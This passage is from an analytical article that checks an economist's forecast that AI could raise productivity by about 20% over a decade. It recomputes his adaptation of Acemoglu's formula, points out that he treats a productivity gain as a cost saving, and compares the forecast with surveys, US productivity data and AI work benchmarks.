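- 23%, the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years
- 27%, the average saving in labor costs on each task
- 57%, labor's share of the cost of those tasks

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The result is a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers it to around 0.5%, because he expects AI to help less with tasks that are harder to learn. In both papers, Merali keeps the first and last numbers on the list and changes the other two.

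### The 2024 forecast

The 27% is the average of two early results that Merali cites, 14% for call-center workers and 40% for writing tasks. Merali argued that both would have been higher with better models, and used data from the translators in his experiment to estimate how much higher. By his calculation, a model the size of the one used in the call-center study would give translators 54.9% of the benefit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model he tested. A model the size of the original ChatGPT would give them 72.8%. He assumed that the same ratios hold for other kinds of work, so he divided 14% by 0.549 to get 25.5% for call-center workers, and 40% by 0.728 to get 54.9% for writing tasks.

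He then extended the trend to models trained with 10³⁰ operations, which the research institute Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, and allowed the rest of the decade for people to adopt them. This raised the two gains to 39.1% and 84.4%, an average of about 61%.

That last step is hard to reproduce. Merali's two ratios imply that each tenfold increase in compute adds 17.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's benefit. At that rate, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would help about 1.8 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but his forecast figures imply only about 1.5 times. Using 1.8 would have raised his forecast to about 8%.

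Merali also dropped the 23%. Acemoglu took that number from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to buy cameras and other equipment before it saves anything. The AI help for all of Merali's translators together cost less than a dollar, so he assumed that using an LLM would be profitable wherever it helps:

0.199 × 0.612 × 0.57 ≈ 0.069

This change has a bigger effect than the scaling law. If we put the 23% back, the forecast falls to 1.6%. Merali is right that a number from computer vision fits chatbots badly. But the price of running a model is only one of the costs of using it, and his 100% leaves out what a firm may also have to spend on training its staff, connecting the model to its records and reorganizing the work around it.

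### The 2025 forecast

For the second forecast, Merali replaced the 27% with results from his own experiment. He started from the 81% gain in earnings per minute, assumed that task time would keep falling by 8% a year, and used year five to represent the decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.751

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

So people doing exposed tasks would be 175% more productive than people without AI, and the economy as a whole would gain about 20%. (It is a coincidence that the answer matches the share of exposed tasks.)

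Merali's forecast of 19.9% comes from making three changes to Acemoglu's calculation, which gives 0.7% with its original inputs. Treating every exposed task as profitable raises the result to 3.1%, replacing the 27% with 81% raises it to 9.2%, and adding five more years of progress in the models raises it to 19.9%. In January 2026 Merali wrote that Acemoglu's framework produces this number "just by incorporating scaling", but scaling is only the last of the three changes.

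Merali gives no range for the forecast. Each alternative in this table comes from changing one input in his formula and keeping the others the same, and none of them is his own estimate.

| Change to the 2025 calculation | Gain over the decade |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Models stop improving | 9.2% |
| AI users start with a 50% gain instead of 81% | 14.5% |
| Firms can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks | 4.6% |
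| Task time falls by 0.5% a year | 9.7% |
| Task time falls by 15% a year | 35% |
| Year ten represents the decade instead of year five | 36% |
| A cost saving replaces the productivity gain | 7.2% |

The 50% row uses the unadjusted gain in Merali's own data, which is a safer starting point than his 81%. The 0.5% and 15% rows are the ends of the plausible range for his yearly trend, and that uncertainty alone moves the forecast from about 10% to 35%. The forecast also double counts some of the gain, because the 8% trend includes part of the one-time benefit of having any AI model, which the 81% already covers.

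#### A productivity gain is not a cost saving

The bottom row of the table matters most. Acemoglu's formula multiplies the share of affected tasks by "average task-level cost savings", and a cost saving can never exceed 100%. Merali enters 175%. Someone who is 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much work in an hour, so each piece of work takes 1/2.75, or 36%, of the time it used to. The labor saving is therefore 64%:

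0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 ≈ 0.072

Even if AI did every exposed task without human labor, the formula would give only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%. Merali's forecast is well above that maximum.

Acemoglu himself treated a productivity increase as an equal saving. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, economist Alex Imas's running review of the evidence, describes the 14% from the call center as an increase in issues resolved per hour. That corresponds to a saving of about 12%, so the mistake made little difference. With a 175% increase, it nearly triples the answer.

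One reason to go above 7% is that Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and a 64% saving is large. When work gets that much cheaper, clients usually buy more of it. If they kept their total spending on exposed work constant, the gain would be about 12% (2.75 raised to the power 0.113, the exposed labor's share of the economy). To reach 20%, the additional work would have to be as valuable as the original work. For example, a company that used to commission four market reports a year would have to get as much value from each of seven more as it did from each of the first four.

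#### Why the true figure could still be higher

Merali thinks 20% may be too low, and some of his reasons are good. His formula keeps the mix of tasks in the economy fixed, so it leaves out new kinds of work that AI makes possible. It also leaves out faster research. His example is AI that predicts the structure of proteins, which can speed up discoveries in biology even if it saves no time on tasks like writing memos. In the 2024 paper he also cited a study of materials discovery by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in that study's data.

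His choice of year five is also cautious. For a forecast of the economy's productivity gain after ten years, the natural input is year ten, which gives 36% by his method. The 81% is an average over thirteen models going back to Llama-2, so the best model of 2025 may have helped more.

But once the formula uses a cost saving, moving to year ten raises the labor saving only from 64% to 76%, and the forecast from 7.2% to 8.6%. A much larger gain would have to come mostly from research and new tasks, which Merali's experiments didn't measure. The estimate also assumes that firms adopt AI wherever it helps, so "lower bound" is too strong. His 20% forecast could still turn out to be right, but his experiments don't show that it will.

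### How the forecast compares with others

A 20% gain over ten years is about 1.8% a year on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. The information-technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. That comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The corrected forecast of 7.2% is about 0.7% a year, close to what the boom added.

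The 69 economists in the survey expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but their forecasts for GDP and productivity stayed near historical trends. On average they gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Under that scenario the median economist expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year by 2050, against 2.5% in their main forecast. They also expected fewer people to be in the labor force, so productivity growth would have to rise by somewhat more than one percentage point. Merali's 20% therefore implies a boost at least comparable to the one these economists expected under very rapid progress.

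The economists gave several reasons why better AI might not raise growth quickly. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centers take years to build. They also expected human labor to remain a bottleneck in some sectors. Merali's formula does not account for such delays, because it applies the full gain to every exposed task.

Other researchers have used Acemoglu's framework and reached very different forecasts. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reduces it to the share of activity that AI affects and the cost savings from adopting it. In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) compared Acemoglu's forecast with one based on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude. Both put the share of wages that AI could affect at 18–20%, yet one forecast was about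 sixteen times the other. The gap came from the assumed speedup, which was 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments and 9 to 12 times in the usage data. Merali's figure of 2.75 times falls between those ranges. If the speedup drives these forecasts, experiments like his are the right kind of evidence to collect, and it is important that they measure speed well.

### What the US data show so far

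US productivity has been growing at a healthy rate, but more slowly than Merali's forecast would require if the gains came evenly over time. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies a lot, and the release contains no explanation for the increase.

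Economists disagree about how much of this growth is due to AI. Imas reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind the call-center study, estimated US productivity growth at 2.7% in 2025 and saw AI's effect in it. Jason Furman, who had been skeptical, came to agree in March 2026. But Furman also calculated that productivity had grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, so the latest yearly figure is no higher than the recent norm. In April 2026 a speaker at a New York Fed advisory panel (2026) argued that AI had so far had a limited effect on overall productivity growth.

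Evidence from companies suggests smaller gains than Merali forecast. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which Imas summarizes, about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If that pace continued for a decade, the gain would be just under 5%.

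Governments have started to rely on forecasts like these. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official US budget projections, added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that if the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, the forecasting error could add roughly $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

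### Reception

Merali's 20% forecast has had little public scrutiny outside the comments on his own LessWrong post. Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in January 2026 without assessing the forecast, and web searches found no published critique of his use of Acemoglu's formula. The recruitment site Prolific lists one citation for Merali's second paper. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) cites the translation study.

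### Why he wants to test people and AI together

Merali calls Acemoglu's framework for AI and growth "famously pessimistic" and objects that it leaves out many of the ways AI could raise output. He agrees with Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson, who have called for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system do a task together. He thinks economic forecasts should rest on what people achieve with AI, because a model's score alone can be misleading.

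The best-known economic benchmarks work differently. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, experts compare a model's finished document or spreadsheet with one made by a professional. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that only five tasks per occupation are public. Merali also mentions APEX, from the company Mercor. In Mercor's related benchmark, APEX-Agents, a model works in a cluttered file system on tasks from banking, consulting and law, and another AI model checks its answers against a list of facts.

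Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that people take an average of seven hours on GDPval tasks and two hours on APEX-Agents tasks, both much longer than the 26 minutes in Merali's experiment. But in both benchmarks the model gets one set of instructions and produces one result, and nobody asks it to clarify or revise. Brand and Burnham expect that as scores rise, workers will spend more of their time delegating tasks and checking the results. A benchmark that grades only the model's output doesn't measure how well people do either.

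Merali's results support his view, since people using the strongest models got lower grades than those models got alone. But the results also suggest a problem with it, because an employer may eventually stop asking people to do tasks that a model does better alone. For those tasks, GDPval would be the better guide to what happens next.

### ECONbench and the longer trials

In January 2026 Merali announced two projects. For one of them, ECONbench, he plans to have a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts do standardized tasks each time a company releases a major model. He wants to track productivity in near real time because a one-off experiment can be out of date before he publishes it, a problem his first two experiments both have.

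A standing panel could also make his estimates more precise. People work at very different speeds. If times on ECONbench vary as much as they did among his translators, he would need roughly 3,000 submissions per model to reliably detect an 8% difference between two models using separate groups of people. The 2025 experiment had about 24 per model. Comparing each person with their own earlier times removes much of that variation, so he could use far fewer submissions with a panel.

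The drawback is that people on a panel also learn. Someone who has done six rounds of consulting tasks with AI will probably be faster in the seventh, even if the new model is no better than the last. Merali could separate this learning from improvements in the models by randomly giving some of the panel an older model in each round. He would also need new tasks of equal difficulty each time, because people remember old ones and newer models may have been trained on them. He hasn't published a plan for handling either problem.

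The second project will repeat his experiments using machine-learning research and scientific work that takes several days. This would address one of the main limits of his evidence, that gains on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, as the evaluator METR found when it timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks averaging two hours. The programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to time people instead of asking them whether AI sped them up.

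Cost will be a serious constraint. At the pay rates of the 2025 experiment, three eight-hour days of work would cost about $830 per person, or $1,660 with the quality bonus. Three hundred such projects would cost between $250,000 and $500,000, several times his 2024 grant of $54,650. He may have to compare fewer models, perhaps one old and one new. He could then learn whether progress in models helps with long projects, but not the shape of the trend.

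Web searches found no published results from either project as of early December 2026.
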